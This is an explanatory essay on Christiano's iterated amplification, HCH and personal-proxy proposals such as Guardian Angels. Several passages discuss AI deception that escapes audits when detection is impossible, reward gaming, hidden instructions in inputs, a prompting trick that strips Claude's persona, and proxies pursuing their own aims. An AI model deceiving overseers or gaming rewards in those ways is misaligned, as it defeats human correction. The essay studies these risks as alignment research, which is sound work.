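Training needs far more answers than one person can write. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second model, H′, to decide in H's place which subquestion to ask next and what final answer to give.

Four processes run at the same time. H answers some questions with the help of the current main model, and the system records her choices. H′ trains on those records. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with the help of copies of the main model. The main model trains on the resulting questions and answers.

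H′ should need much less data than a model learning the whole task, because it only has to learn how H splits questions and combines answers. In the toy experiments, tens of thousands of examples of splitting questions were enough, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions. But H′ needs new examples from H throughout training, because H gets better subanswers as the main model improves and responds to them differently.

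H′ is itself a proxy for H in one narrow role, and training it is another step where her judgement can be lost. If H would stop and object to a strange subanswer, but did so only twice in the recorded examples, H′ may learn the rest of how she works and miss this habit. The program that stood in for H in the experiments could return a question mark when the subanswers contradicted each other. A real H would need some equivalent, and H′ would have to learn when to use it.

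### The arithmetic of the tree

The reason for repeating the loop is that the amount of human thought behind each answer grows exponentially. Suppose A[0] imitates H alone, which counts as one human step, and H may ask ten subquestions. If S(n) is the number of steps behind an answer from A[n], then

S(0) = 1 and S(n) = 1 + 10 × S(n−1)

because H does one step herself and each of her ten subquestions goes to a copy of the previous model. This gives 1, 11, 111 and so on, or in general

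S(n) = (10^(n+1) − 1) / 9

The table converts this into working time, at fifteen minutes a step and 2,000 hours a year.

| Rounds (n) | Human steps | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15 minutes |
| 1 | 11 | 2 hours 45 minutes |
| 2 | 111 | about 28 hours |
| 3 | 1,111 | about 278 hours |
| 4 | 11,111 | about 1.4 years |
| 8 | 111,111,111 | about 13,900 years |

To produce one training example for A[4], H does a single step and calls A[3] ten times. Nobody carries out the 11,111 steps, because distillation has already trained A[3] to approximate the output of the lower layers.

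Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, suggests that a thousand competent people working for ten years could make substantial progress on preventing nuclear war. Few people can assemble such a team, but an AI assistant might do comparable work much faster and more cheaply. The team's work would total 10,000 person-years, which the tree passes at n = 8.

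These figures count steps but don't measure their quality. If A[1]'s answers are slightly worse than those of the team it learned to imitate, A[2] learns from a team with slightly worse helpers than the formula assumes, and the shortfall can build up over successive rounds.

### HCH, the limit of the loop

If the rounds continued forever and each model copied its team perfectly, the result would be HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. He is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without end. Christiano set out the idea in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first posted in January 2016. He thought it was the best available way to define a person's enlightened judgement precisely, though it had plenty of problems.

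The definition of HCH is circular. A commenter under the post pointed out that many different machines might satisfy it, including some odd ones. If Hugh always passed his question on to the machine and repeated its answer, a machine that answered "purple" to everything would fit the definition. Defining HCH in levels removes this ambiguity. Level 0 is Hugh alone, level 1 is Hugh consulting level 0, and so on. HCH is the limit of this sequence, which no real system reaches. IDA builds its models in the same order.

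In weak HCH, a person can only receive a question, ask subquestions, and return an answer. In strong HCH, the people can also communicate with each other directly and read from and write to a shared memory. Christiano usually uses "HCH" to mean the strong form.

The difference matters when a task requires accumulated knowledge. Suppose Hugh knows no calculus and someone asks him to design a rocket. In weak HCH, a copy can pass what it works out only up its own branch, so a copy elsewhere that needs the same mathematics has to start again. In strong HCH, the copies could write a calculus textbook into the shared memory for all of them to use. Zhu thinks strong HCH could do this but is unsure how it would work in detail.

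With a shared memory, people following simple rules can carry out any computation, just as ants can build a colony that none of them understands. The output of such a system may be impressive, but it is less clear in what sense that output is still Hugh's judgement. Zhu lists this among the open problems and asks whether people can split up every important task without in effect building an AI out of "human transistors".

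Supporters also have to explain why more thinking by ordinary people would add up to extraordinary thinking. They argue that people above some threshold of general ability can eventually work out anything, given enough time, memory and help. Christiano thinks most people are above this threshold and chimpanzees are not. Zhu illustrates the argument with Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ, down to 120, makes progress 100 times slower. Then a person with an IQ of 120 could prove it in 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion years.

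On the assumptions in the table, the tree would pass two billion working years at n = 14, which is why supporters don't worry about enormous numbers. The weak point is the exchange rate. If a person with an IQ of 140 can never reach some insight, however long they think, the ratio at that step is infinite and no number of rounds makes up for it.

### Imitation or approval

In the loop described so far, distillation works by imitation, with the next model learning to predict the team's answer. The tree arithmetic and HCH both belong to this version. Alternatively, the model can propose an answer or an action, and the team's rating of it becomes the reward. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in 2018 but suspected that many important applications would use a reward. In comments that Nguyen reproduces, Christiano says he prefers to distil by maximising the overseer's approval.

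In the planner example, imitation trains the next model on H's conclusion that the bus line costs more. Under approval, the model proposes its own comparison, and H scores it after asking the copies whether the estimate includes replacement vehicles and whether the construction costs match those of similar projects. The model might find a comparison that neither H nor the copies would have thought of, as long as they can recognise it as good.

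*Humans Consulting HCH* describes a separate limit for this version, in which the system produces the output that would score highest with a person who can consult the same system. Christiano's intuition was that this version could probably make full use of the underlying learning algorithm and that the prediction-based version probably could not, but he was unsure about both.

The overseer rates an action without waiting to see the outcome, as the engineer did when grading single steps of a review. Zhu compares this to giving a score from 1 to 5. If H were the only overseer, this method would limit the system. Christiano replies that the overseer in IDA is the whole team, which is stronger than the model being trained. The team's view of the long-term consequences is likely to be better than the model's, so the model loses little by deferring to it.

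Training on a reward also brings back the danger that the engineer faced with her ratings, while imitation avoids much of it. Zhu describes a combination in which imitation gets the new model started, and training on the team's approval is then mainly what keeps it aligned. Other people or AIs try to create situations in which the model would turn against its overseer, so that training can correct this. Zhu thinks people often mistakenly believe that Christiano's plan relies on imitation alone, an impression that the comparison with AlphaGo Zero might give.

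### The inductive argument

The case that the final system would be aligned has the form of a proof by induction:

1. The first model, A[0], is aligned with H.
2. If A[n] is aligned with H, so is the team Amplify(H, A[n]).
3. If the team is aligned with H, so is A[n+1], the model that distillation produces from it.
4. Therefore every later model is aligned with H.

The argument is attractive because, if its premises hold, its conclusion follows however capable the models become. Nobody has to check a superhuman system directly, because each model has a slightly stronger overseer that has already passed the same test. But if one round fails, the guarantee is lost for every later round.

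The first premise is the easiest to believe. A[0] learns tasks that H understands, from her own examples and ratings. Zhu suggests starting with a question-answering system that has limited time to think, so that it is too weak to do anything dangerous without H noticing. To be corrigible, it needs only a rough understanding of her wishes.

Supporters defend the second premise by pointing out that H directs the work and that every copy is trying to help. Christiano adds that nothing in the process selects for misaligned behaviour. Zhu concedes that this is not enough, because helpful agents can still produce a bad result together. For example, if H wants to increase YouTube's revenue, one group of agents might decide that more views would help, and another group, which knows nothing about the revenue, might raise the number of views by counting each one three times.

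Christiano proposes two protections. One, reliability amplification, sends the same subquestion to several copies and compares their answers. If each step goes wrong 1% of the time, a tree of 11,111 steps contains about 111 errors. With three independent copies and a majority vote, the error rate per step falls to about 0.03%, which leaves about three errors, but each subquestion takes roughly three times as much compute. This works only if the copies fail independently. Nguyen gives the example of Kim, who would never steal for fun unless a certain attractive person suggested it. If every copy of Kim hears the suggestion, they all vote to steal.

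Security amplification deals with inputs of this kind by limiting how much of them any copy sees. If the question were why the Roman Empire was so successful, the person at the top of the tree would see only the question and short answers from below. Copies at the bottom would read small pieces of text, hopefully too short to contain anything that could corrupt them. Christiano paid a commenter named Eric Langlois $3,000 for the objection that the system as a whole could still carry out harmful instructions hidden in its input, even if no single copy ever saw enough to be corrupted.

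That payment came from a competition Christiano announced in March 2018 in *Prize for probable problems*, which offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. The largest award, $5,000, went to Wei Dai for points about the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces. That spring, Yudkowsky objected in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that he could see no single consistent way to fill in the details that would make the whole scheme work.

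The third premise relies on the team being more capable than the model it trains. Zhu describes the loop as two steps forward and one step back, because the new model is more capable than the old one but much less capable than the team. With that advantage, the team can examine the model's plans and question it about its reasons.

Full examinations are expensive, so they would happen at random with a severe penalty for deception. Suppose a deceptive answer earns an extra reward *g* if it goes undetected and costs *L* if the team catches it, and the chance of catching it is *p*. Honest answers then earn more on average when

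*pL* > (1 − *p*)*g*

If the team catches one deception in a hundred, the penalty has to be more than 99 times the gain to deter deception. The chance of catching a deception, *p*, is the chance that the team examines it multiplied by the chance that the examination succeeds. If the team cannot recognise a certain kind of deception, *p* is zero for that kind and no penalty is large enough.

Christiano therefore wants the team to know at least as much as the model about anything that bears on the model's choices, a property he calls ascription universality. Roughly, whenever the team disagrees with a computationally simpler system, the team should be right. He also wants models that can explain their reasoning, but Zhu acknowledges that nobody can guarantee the explanations would match what happens inside the model. Even a perfect reward does not determine what the trained model is trying to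 do, so its behavior in untested situations remains uncertain.

Christiano expected at least one of the two steps, amplification or distillation, to contain almost all the difficulty of alignment. He saw the scheme's advantage as breaking one hard problem into two that look easier.

### Why small errors might shrink

Zhu compares the drift in values over many rounds to a manager's instructions passing through a hundred people. Christiano guards against this drift by replacing "aligned" in the premises with "corrigible", because a corrigible system would help correct its own errors about what H wants. *Corrigibility* describes the range of starting points from which this works as a broad basin of attraction.

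A simple formula shows how much depends on this. Let *e* be the size of the error in a model's idea of what H wants, *c* the share of the old error that survives a round, and *d* the new error that each round adds:

*e*[n+1] = *c* × *e*[n] + *d*

Suppose *d* is 0.01 and the first model has no error. If nothing corrects old error, *c* is 1 and the error reaches 1 after a hundred rounds. If each round removes a fifth of the old error, *c* is 0.8 and the error never exceeds 0.05.

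Christiano in effect claims that *c* is below 1 for any model that is already corrigible enough, though his reasons are informal. Zhu compares corrigibility to extreme caution, because a person who is very worried about making mistakes wants to get better at spotting them and so becomes more careful still. The comparison is persuasive for a person who starts out worried in the right way, but it is little help in training that worry into a model or checking that it is there. Christiano accepts that some small changes to an agent would push it out of the basin, and thinks the task is to design agents for which such changes are unlikely.

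The claim is still disputed. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a December 2025 post, treats the basin as an abstract description of a more ordinary process in which engineers test a system, find problems and fix them. On that account, the AI needs to be corrigible so that it does not interfere with the engineers, who do the correcting. The formula's *c* would then depend on how good they are at finding faults.

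### Why the result has to compete

A system that does very little could satisfy the premises, so Christiano also requires aligned AI to compete with unaligned AI. When he wrote *Prize for probable problems*, he was looking for aligned counterparts to reinforcement learning, including the kind used in AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero. He thought reinforcement learning was the most likely route to powerful AI in the short term and an especially hard case for alignment.

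Zhu explains the requirement with an arms race between two countries. Both know that powerful AI might escape their control, but neither will accept a weaker AI than its rival has. If an aligned system performs nearly as well as an unaligned one, both can use one without falling behind, and their AIs might help them negotiate a treaty. In a worse version, the countries fight and one of them takes over the world. Zhu considers even this better than human extinction. IDA is meant only to keep AI systems under their operators' control, so the operators' own conduct would remain a political problem.

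There are reasons to think IDA could meet the requirement. The trained model is an ordinary model that costs no more to run than any other of its size. Christiano also says the rounds would happen alongside normal training, so the calendar time would be the same. Training does take more computation, since every training answer requires running the whole team. In the toy experiments, it took about twice as much for each question. The human time needed is harder to predict and depends largely on how well H′ works.

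Christiano told Nguyen that aligned models might be good enough to help people in important ways even if they did not make full use of the available techniques, data and computing power. For instance, they might help researchers find a better approach to alignment.

One commenter on the prize post argued that a nearly competitive system could make matters worse. People may be tempted to use a method that looks safe but has no theory behind it, and policymakers may dismiss its unsolved problems as too technical. They might hold back if the only system available were obviously dangerous. The worry is reasonable, since the method's own supporters call it unfinished. But it applies to any partial progress on safety, and it is weaker if developers would deploy the dangerous system anyway.

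### Relatives and later uses

The method most similar to IDA is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the one that persuades her. Both methods break a hard question into smaller ones that a person can follow. In IDA, an independent copy with no stake in the main question answers each subquestion, whereas in debate the answers come from debaters with an incentive to defend one side, so the judge relies on the opponent to expose bad answers. Christiano and Irving regard the two methods as nearly equivalent and expect either both or neither to work.

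The 2018 paper *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposed another method in this family, recursive reward modelling. AI systems trained on earlier tasks help a person evaluate the next system, which is trained using her evaluations as a reward. Christiano says the method fits the general framework of iterated amplification, though its inventors developed it mostly independently.

The forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, as quoted in *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports*, uses "iterated distillation and amplification" in a second sense, to mean a way for AI systems to become more capable. It reports that early versions have worked for years on tasks with easily verified answers. The loop is the same, but on such tasks an automatic check can replace the person's judgement, as the rules of Go do for AlphaGo Zero. Evidence that this kind of training raises ability therefore doesn't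 support the inductive argument.

Researchers were still arguing about the foundations of Christiano's version in 2026. Posts that link to *Corrigibility* include *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* from March and *Against Corrigibility* from June.

Google DeepMind uses the term "amplified oversight" for a person and AI systems overseeing another AI together. It is the first of three steps by which Shah and colleagues hope to train an aligned model. The developers first improve their ability to judge the model's behaviour, then use those judgements to guide it, and finally work out which further situations need oversight so that the model behaves well in all of them.

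The plan from Shah and colleagues requires less of amplification than the inductive argument does. Amplification has to work only for systems that might plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale, not for arbitrarily capable ones. Shah and colleagues assume that general ability will not jump suddenly as computing power and research effort grow, which would give developers a chance to test and repair the method as systems improve. They also prepare for the possibility that the method fails and training produces a model that works against them. Their second line of defence is to treat the model as an untrusted insider, restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

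## The case for building a proxy of each person

IDA needs H in every round to split up questions, combine answers or rate results. The 2018 design already gives most of this work to H′, a model that learns from records of how she does it. Several authors would go further and build a proxy that predicts what a particular person would write, choose or approve of, even outside these tasks. Most have reasons unrelated to IDA. They think general chatbots serve their users badly, or that a copy of a person is easier to trust than an invented character. A sufficiently faithful proxy could also do H's job in each round, leaving her to check and correct it.

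### Putting a predicted person in the loop

Christiano described the basic arrangement in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. Whenever an autonomous system needs human feedback, it predicts what a person would say if asked and acts on that prediction. It also flips a biased coin, which in his example comes up heads 0.001% of the time. On heads, the person reviews the case and gives her judgement, which may come long after the decision. These rare consultations supply training data, keep her in practice, and give the predictor a definite event to predict.

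If one round of IDA needs a million worked answers and each takes fifteen minutes, H would need 125 working years to write them all. At Christiano's rate she would write only ten, which would take two and a half hours.

A model starting from nothing could not learn how she works from ten examples. H′ needed tens of thousands in the toy experiments, and 20,000 would take a person two and a half working years. Christiano's rate therefore assumes a predictor that has already learned a lot about her from other sources. In his example, someone who hears her say "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that she would object to a plan that involves dropping them. A proxy trained on years of her letters and decisions might likewise predict that she would distrust suspiciously round estimates, even if this never came up while she was splitting questions for H′.

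With P for the proxy, the loop becomes

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(P, A[n]))

The inductive argument now needs an extra premise, that P does roughly what H would have done in situations she has never faced. P will inevitably face such situations because each round gives it better subanswers than H has ever received. Random checks can test the premise if there are enough of them. If P goes wrong in 1% of cases, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one mistake. But at one check per 100,000 decisions, the system would make 30 million decisions before completing those checks, so the early rounds would need far more checking than Christiano's example suggests.

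P's predictions may also be better than the judgements H would make in a hurry, because H can spend hours on each case that the coin selects and P learns to predict her considered judgement. Christiano proposes a test that involves recording the circumstances of some decisions, letting people deliberate about them at length, and seeing whether an AI or a person predicts the outcome more accurately. He accepts that a weak predictor will miss errors that a human overseer would catch. He also points out that a system with a motive to exclude the person would have many ways to do so, with or without a predictor.

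A proxy could also be the starting model, A[0], which is meant to imitate H working alone. If the proxy filled both roles, the first round would be a copy of H consulting copies of H, which is the first level of HCH.

### The amplifier frame

"Amplify" has two senses in this literature. Christiano uses it to mean building a slower, more capable overseer whose answers train the next AI. Writers on personal AI usually mean helping a user get more done. A spreadsheet amplifies an accountant only in the second sense, because it does nothing to help her judge work that is beyond her. The team in IDA amplifies H in the first sense, but it may take a hundred times as long over a question as she would alone, so it is a poor way to raise her output until distillation produces a fast version.

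*LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants*, a 2025 LessWrong post, mostly uses "amplifier" in the productivity sense but connects it to Christiano's. It objects to training a language model to be an assistant, a separate character with its own personality, whose goals include serving the user. An amplifier would instead predict what the user would have produced with more time, energy or resources. It would take the current state of something, such as a document or an inbox, plus evidence of what the user intends, and output a new state.

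Most requests translate easily into questions about what the user would do. "Write an essay on the Civil War" becomes "What essay would I write if I spent several hours on research and writing?" A request to book a good Thai restaurant becomes a prediction of the steps the user would take after thinking very carefully about the choice. "How are you doing?" has no sensible translation because, in this framing, there is no separate assistant to ask about.

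The case for safety is that such predictions concern a real person. A perfect autocomplete program would never do anything sinister unless the user was about to type something sinister. This reassurance weakens as the imagined circumstances become less like anything that could happen, and the post ranks four cases from ordinary to strange, using the example of a user who wants a work of fiction:

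1. She works alone for a few hours and writes an amateur short story. This could easily happen, but a model trained only on such cases will never exceed human ability.
2. She has a year. The post names IDA as a simple technique for approximating this, with the caveat that her simulated self keeps losing its memory and delegating to copies.
3. She also has money. With $1,000 she might take a writing class, hire an editor and commission illustrations, and with $1 million she could hire a team to make a film. The model now has to simulate the people she hires, who have their own goals and may deceive her.
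4. A helpful, harmless and honest assistant does all the work for free. Nobody can say what such a character would do under pressure or in ten years' time, because no such character existed before the chatbots that imitate it.

Ordinary chatbots are therefore the strangest case on the list. Training them with rewards makes this worse, because a model that maximises a score is hardly predicting anyone. The post makes what it calls a wild guess that a model whose starting behaviour is vaguely defined will begin to game its rewards after less training than one that starts by predicting the user.

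The post was a small trial of the idea. Its author used a prompting trick to make Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 model drop its assistant persona, then had it predict the finished text from earlier writing and an outline. The author had to edit the drafts heavily and write some parts from scratch, but thought the method saved a decent amount of time. A commenter doubted that the model had really dropped the persona rather than pretending to, and suggested checks such as asking it for random numbers, since tuned chatbots tend to repeat the same few. Even if the result is accepted, the trial covers only the mildest kind of counterfactual, which is what the user would produce with a few hours of work.

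### Alignment as uploading

Cole Wyeth makes a much larger claim in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025). He starts from an imagined case. If someone scanned your brain and ran a faster copy on a computer, the copy would be more capable than you and would probably still care about what happens to you. Alignment between a weaker and a stronger agent is therefore possible in principle, and Wyeth suspects that this is essentially the only way to get it. He calls the copy an emulation, and he defines four claims about it:

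- Weak upload sufficiency: a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original.
- Strong upload sufficiency: near-perfect alignment between the two is possible, and the emulation can even act purely on the wishes its original had before the upload.
- Weak upload necessity: for a typical person, it is very difficult in practice to build a smarter agent aligned with her unless an emulation of her is at its centre, explicitly or implicitly.
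- Strong upload necessity: a perfectly aligned successor has to be an emulation.

Wyeth is confident that weak sufficiency holds. He thinks a typical emulation that became all-powerful would protect its original and never agree to have her taken apart for raw materials. He believes strong sufficiency roughly holds for some people and not for others, because nothing forces anyone to cooperate with their own copy. He finds strong necessity plausible for nearly everyone.

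Wyeth believes such a proxy is necessary because a person's values may be about as complicated as her mind, in which case working out exactly what she values requires running something like her mind. Many values also refer to the person who holds them. Wyeth, for example, wants to solve mathematical problems himself for the next ten thousand years, not just to have somebody solve them. Friends who care about each other seem to be a counterexample, but he thinks close friends do so by simulating each other in detail, which supports his view. He accepts as a possible exception that a selfless altruist might be well aligned with other altruists who are nothing like copies of her. He knows of no watertight mathematical argument on either side.

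Weak necessity conflicts with Christiano's view that a rough model of a person is enough for corrigibility. If he is right, an AI can be useful and correctable without being close to an emulation. Strong necessity could still be true, but it would matter less, since it concerns only perfect alignment. Imitative IDA is compatible with either view, because HCH consists entirely of copies of H.

Brain scanning of this quality does not exist, so Wyeth proposes learning the emulation by imitation. A program would observe a person's behaviour, act on its best guess about her interests, and keep improving that guess. He thinks the program would need to be corrigible while it is still an incomplete copy, with the goal of having her complete it.

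Wyeth takes one objection to imitation from Yudkowsky, who compares the learner to an alien actress playing a human. Producing one plausible action takes about as much computation as simulating the person once. Training, however, scores the learner on the probability it gave to the action the person took, and working out probabilities may require many simulations. The learner's task is then harder than being the person, so training might produce a clever planner that works out what she would do without thinking as she does. Wyeth would make prediction easier by giving the learner recordings of the person's brain activity. If these nearly determine her next action, a simulation of her predicts it as well as anything else could. Training would then use older and older recordings, so that the learner could not read off a choice she had already made. It would also need a carefully controlled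 environment, so that the learner has to predict only the person. Wyeth regards this as the biggest obstacle to getting the proposal right.

*Behavior Cloning for Alignment & Immortality* proposes using data that is easier to obtain. A thousand volunteers would wear cameras for fourteen hours a day over five years, producing about 25 million hours of video at an estimated cost of $1.4 million. A model trained on this video would predict each volunteer's next action from everything the camera had recorded before. Video does not capture inner thoughts, but according to the post, it should reveal much more about them than text from the web does.

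Researchers disagree on whether imitation this good would be safe. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to six arguments that advanced imitators could cause human extinction, including one Christiano made in 2016, and conclude that extinction is unlikely. Most of the arguments involve a dangerous subroutine arising inside the imitator. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* makes an argument of this kind. People plan, so a program that copies their decisions well has probably learned to plan, and a planner can have aims of its own. Wyeth agrees with the pessimists about large neural networks trained with current methods, but expects that some imitation method can be made safe.

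He also concedes that emulations would be expensive. Running one faster gives it more time to think, but he expects sped-up emulations to fall further and further behind systems that developers train by ordinary methods. A commenter imagined a company that abandons human minds and builds AIs with a working memory of a million items. Wyeth answered that regulation might forbid this, or that emulations might learn to improve themselves without losing much alignment. His plan would work best if governments paused the more dangerous research while emulations did safety research at perhaps a hundred times human speed.

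### Guardian Angels

The most practical proposal is *Guardian Angels* (2026) by the writer Gwern Branwen, which describes a language model trained to emulate a single user's personality, values and preferences. The user would decide what is worth doing, and the Guardian Angel would do it or supervise other AI agents that do. It would also screen messages for fraud and manipulation. Gwern worries that within a few years he will be as vulnerable as his great-aunt, who stopped trusting herself to deal with phone scams and let her daughter handle all her calls.

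Gwern blames several features of current chatbots for their failure to make him more productive. Training for a single agreeable personality has made their writing uniform. They put little effort into tasks without a checkable answer. Their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, stay fixed after release, so an hour spent correcting a chatbot is mostly lost when the session ends. And because a chatbot is meant to serve anyone, it may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in its input. Gwern also doubts the companies' motives, because having a human approve each step slows the whole system, which gives firms a strong incentive to remove the human.

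The proposed remedy has three parts:

- Continual weight updates: the model keeps training on new text as it arrives, a technique called dynamic evaluation. A correction then changes the model permanently. Mixing in a little old data, perhaps 5%, keeps it from forgetting other skills.
- Active questioning: the model chooses questions whose answers would teach it the most. Gwern thinks this beats recording someone's whole life, because daily life is repetitive and people seldom reveal how they would handle an unusual choice. This counts against the camera proposal.
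- Ensembles: several separately trained models make the same prediction. If they disagree, the system is uncertain and asks the principal.

The assistant should ask questions often at first, then only a few hard ones a day. Gwern thinks an assistant that never asks anything would be untrustworthy. Ensembles can miss some errors, though, because models trained on the same person's data can make the same mistake. Christiano's random consultations would catch some of these mistakes because they don't depend on the system detecting its own uncertainty.

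Gwern's target is a hundredfold increase in productivity. He writes less than one good piece a month, so a hundred times as many would be about three a day. In an eight-hour day, he would have about 160 minutes to read, criticise and spot-check each one. He chose this target because small improvements to existing chatbots wouldn't be enough to reach it, but it still doesn't require anyone to oversee millions of superintelligent systems. A thousandfold increase would leave about fifteen minutes per piece, too little for him to check the work properly, so he would need something like a proxy to check it for him.

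He thinks designers should aim for a system that costs more than $1,000 a month at mid-2026 prices. He estimates that updating a model as it runs costs over three times as much as running it, and that an ensemble of three would cost more than six times as much as a single fixed model. Smaller models and shorter inputs might offset some of the extra cost. He expects the first customers to be chief executives, researchers and other heavy users.

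Gwern founded a company, Guardian Angel Intelligence, to pursue the idea, so he has a commercial interest in it. In the summer of 2026 he was exploring a prototype trained on about a gigabyte of his own text, including more than a million chat messages. The prototype would show promise if he could type one sentence, such as "Why pay toilets are not a public good", and get an essay he would publish without heavy revision.

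Gwern says that Guardian Angels cannot solve the larger problems of AI alignment. A personal system can ask its principal what is good, and its values only have to stay close to hers for one lifetime. He thinks this could support more than 99% autonomy, but not the full autonomy that a long-term solution would have to handle.

Wyeth would object to the prototype's starting point. He warns strongly against making an emulation by fine-tuning a large existing model, since the result might start out much smarter than the person and behave differently from her in new situations. He thinks prompting, the method used in the amplifier trial, is worse. Gwern needs less from the copy than Wyeth does, because his principal reads the output every day. Wyeth's warning applies fully if the same system replaces H in a loop where the principal checks only a sample of the output.

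### Which of the proposals contain IDA's loop

Most of the proposals for personal AI train a model on a person's work or judgements, but they lack IDA's stronger overseer and its repeated cycles of amplification and distillation.

| Proposal | What improves on the current model | What the model learns from | Repeated loop? | Assumption about intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDA | H consulting copies of the model | The team's answers or ratings | Yes | The copies try to help H, and training preserves this |
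| Arbital's counterfactual loop | H deliberating for longer | H's judgements in sampled cases | No | The system has no motive to cut H out |
| *LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants* | More time or money, in imagination | The user's own work | Only if it uses IDA | The user would not scheme against herself |
| *Behavior Cloning for Alignment & Immortality* | Nothing at first | Recorded behaviour | No | The volunteers' values are good enough |
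| *Alignment as uploading with more steps* | Faster running, later self-improvement | The person's actions and brain data | No | An emulation cares about its original |
| *Guardian Angels* | Longer thinking, plus the principal's corrections | Corrected and annotated text | Partly | The copy shares its principal's values and asks when unsure |

Guardian Angels come closest to IDA. Gwern gets better writing from language models by having them brainstorm many possibilities, criticise each draft line by line and revise repeatedly. He wants to train the model on the answers he accepts or edits, so that its first drafts improve. The slow process of drafting and revision would then improve the fast model, as in AlphaGo Zero. But the principal judges the results without help. In IDA, copies of the model would check the sources, look for the weakest argument and compare the essay with her earlier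 views before she rated it. The next model would train on that better-informed rating. Guardian Angels can multiply her output, but their training signal gets no better than her unaided judgement.

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Guardian Angels* saw the same gap. Gwern says the system will emulate the principal's outputs "but with higher quality", and the commenter thought this phrase hid nearly all of the alignment problem, because anyone who could make a copy of a person smarter while keeping it loyal to the original and its values intact would have almost solved alignment. The objection seems right for a system far more capable than its principal. It is weaker against Gwern's near-term goal, where "higher quality" often means that the system did the tedious work the principal had no patience for.

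The proposals also differ from IDA in what they mean by alignment. An intent-aligned AI tries to do what H wants because H wants it, whereas a faithful copy of H has H's desires as its own. This matters when those desires concern H herself. If she wants to win a prize, her copy may want to win it itself. The commenter illustrated this with a science-fiction plot in which the digital twin becomes a rival. Gwern calls a Guardian Angel allied with its principal by definition, but that is true only if its copied desires still refer to her. In Christiano's terms, an emulation that accepts correction because it shares its original's values is corrigible only in a fragile way.

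This problem is smaller when the proxy only makes predictions. If the loop uses P to predict what H would say about a tram estimate, P doesn't have to be trying to serve her, and its forecast goes to a system that is. The role of predictor is therefore easier to fill than that of a full emulation, provided P has not developed aims of its own.

### When the counterfactual has no right answer

*LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants* raises the main objection to its own method. Suppose you ask a model for the email you would send your manager if you spent a year perfecting it. No reasonable person would spend a year on an email, and if you did, you might become obsessed or change jobs before you finished. The model can predict many different emails, and no fact about you makes one of them correct. This matters because harmful behaviour could enter unnoticed where nothing specifies what the model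 should produce.

IDA avoids part of this difficulty because it doesn't require predicting what H would do after a year. Each training example records what she actually did in one short session with the helpers she had, so every step has a right answer. The whole tree has no right answer, because nobody can compare its output with what H would have written after a year. The procedure keeps wiping her memory, and a real year would have changed her. The objection therefore becomes a question of whether H should trust the result of many short sessions as her own considered view. HCH was Christiano's attempt to show that she should, and its weaknesses also apply to IDA.

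The short sessions also help limit drift. Wyeth expects an emulation running on its own to diverge from the person it copies unless it keeps studying her. A commenter thought a fast copy of himself would diverge quickly, since he no longer shares all the values he had ten years ago. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse such changes, but the commenter suspected they do so only because they now hold the new values. A copy in IDA works for fifteen minutes and then ends, so it has little time to diverge, though this doesn't prevent errors from building up between rounds.

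Another partial answer is to have the person occasionally do the deliberation being predicted. With Christiano's coin, the predictor forecasts what H will say after three hours with the file, and sometimes she does spend three hours with it. This works for any deliberation a person is willing to do, which covers most decisions but not the year-long novel.

Gwern instead relies on the principal to read the essay and decide whether it is what she would have said, only better. Nobody has to define the year of work that would have produced it. But this brings back the difficulty IDA was meant to overcome, because in 160 minutes she can recognise a good essay on a subject she knows, but not a good security review of a large network.

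### Copying a person's faults

A faithful proxy of a cruel person will be cruel. *Behavior Cloning for Alignment & Immortality* accepts this limit because the AI's values would be no worse than those of the people it copies. But a commenter under Wyeth's post described a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, and argued that an AI perfectly aligned with such a person could be as dangerous as any rogue machine. Another worried that owners of private servers could do whatever they liked to the emulations on them.

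Wyeth responds by proposing to emulate many people, more than ten once the technology has been well tested and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the others can band together and enforce norms against the cruel ones, as people do now. He would also choose the first groups carefully. Whether this works depends on how power is distributed among the copies and how they vote and bargain, and the proposal assumes that the first people copied will choose to share their advantage. Intent alignment doesn't protect against cruel people either, because an AI that faithfully serves a cruel principal is still intent-aligned. The problem comes from the choice of H, and IDA with a human H has it too.

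Ordinary weaknesses are a more immediate concern for the loop. Participants in the discussion of *Guardian Angels* asked what a proxy should do for a woman addicted to sports betting. It could find her better odds or help her stop, and both would match something she wants. Others feared that a copy would share its principal's blind spots and flatter her. One had tried fine-tuning models to match his own behaviour and found the results extremely biased, but another said he got his best help with thinking from models that imitated him and other people. These are anecdotes, but experiments can measure how accurate personal models are.

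In IDA, a blind spot matters more in a proxy than in a person. Suppose the transport planner always forgets that ticket income falls during roadworks. At work, a colleague might remind her. In a tree of 11,111 steps, every copy of her forgets it, so a majority vote among three copies doesn't help. A tree could mix proxies of several people to avoid this, but then it would be less clear whose judgement the answer represents.

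A proxy doesn't have to copy all of a person's faults. The camera proposal would copy her tired and angry decisions along with her good ones, because it predicts whatever she does next. Christiano's arrangement predicts what she would say after taking her time, which should leave out mistakes due to haste or emotional pressure. Gwern wants his system to help the principal develop her ideals rather than settle for her current preferences. He also insists that it never steer her in a direction that does not come from her. These two rules are hard to combine in the case of the woman with the betting habit, because the system has to decide which of her wishes is really hers.

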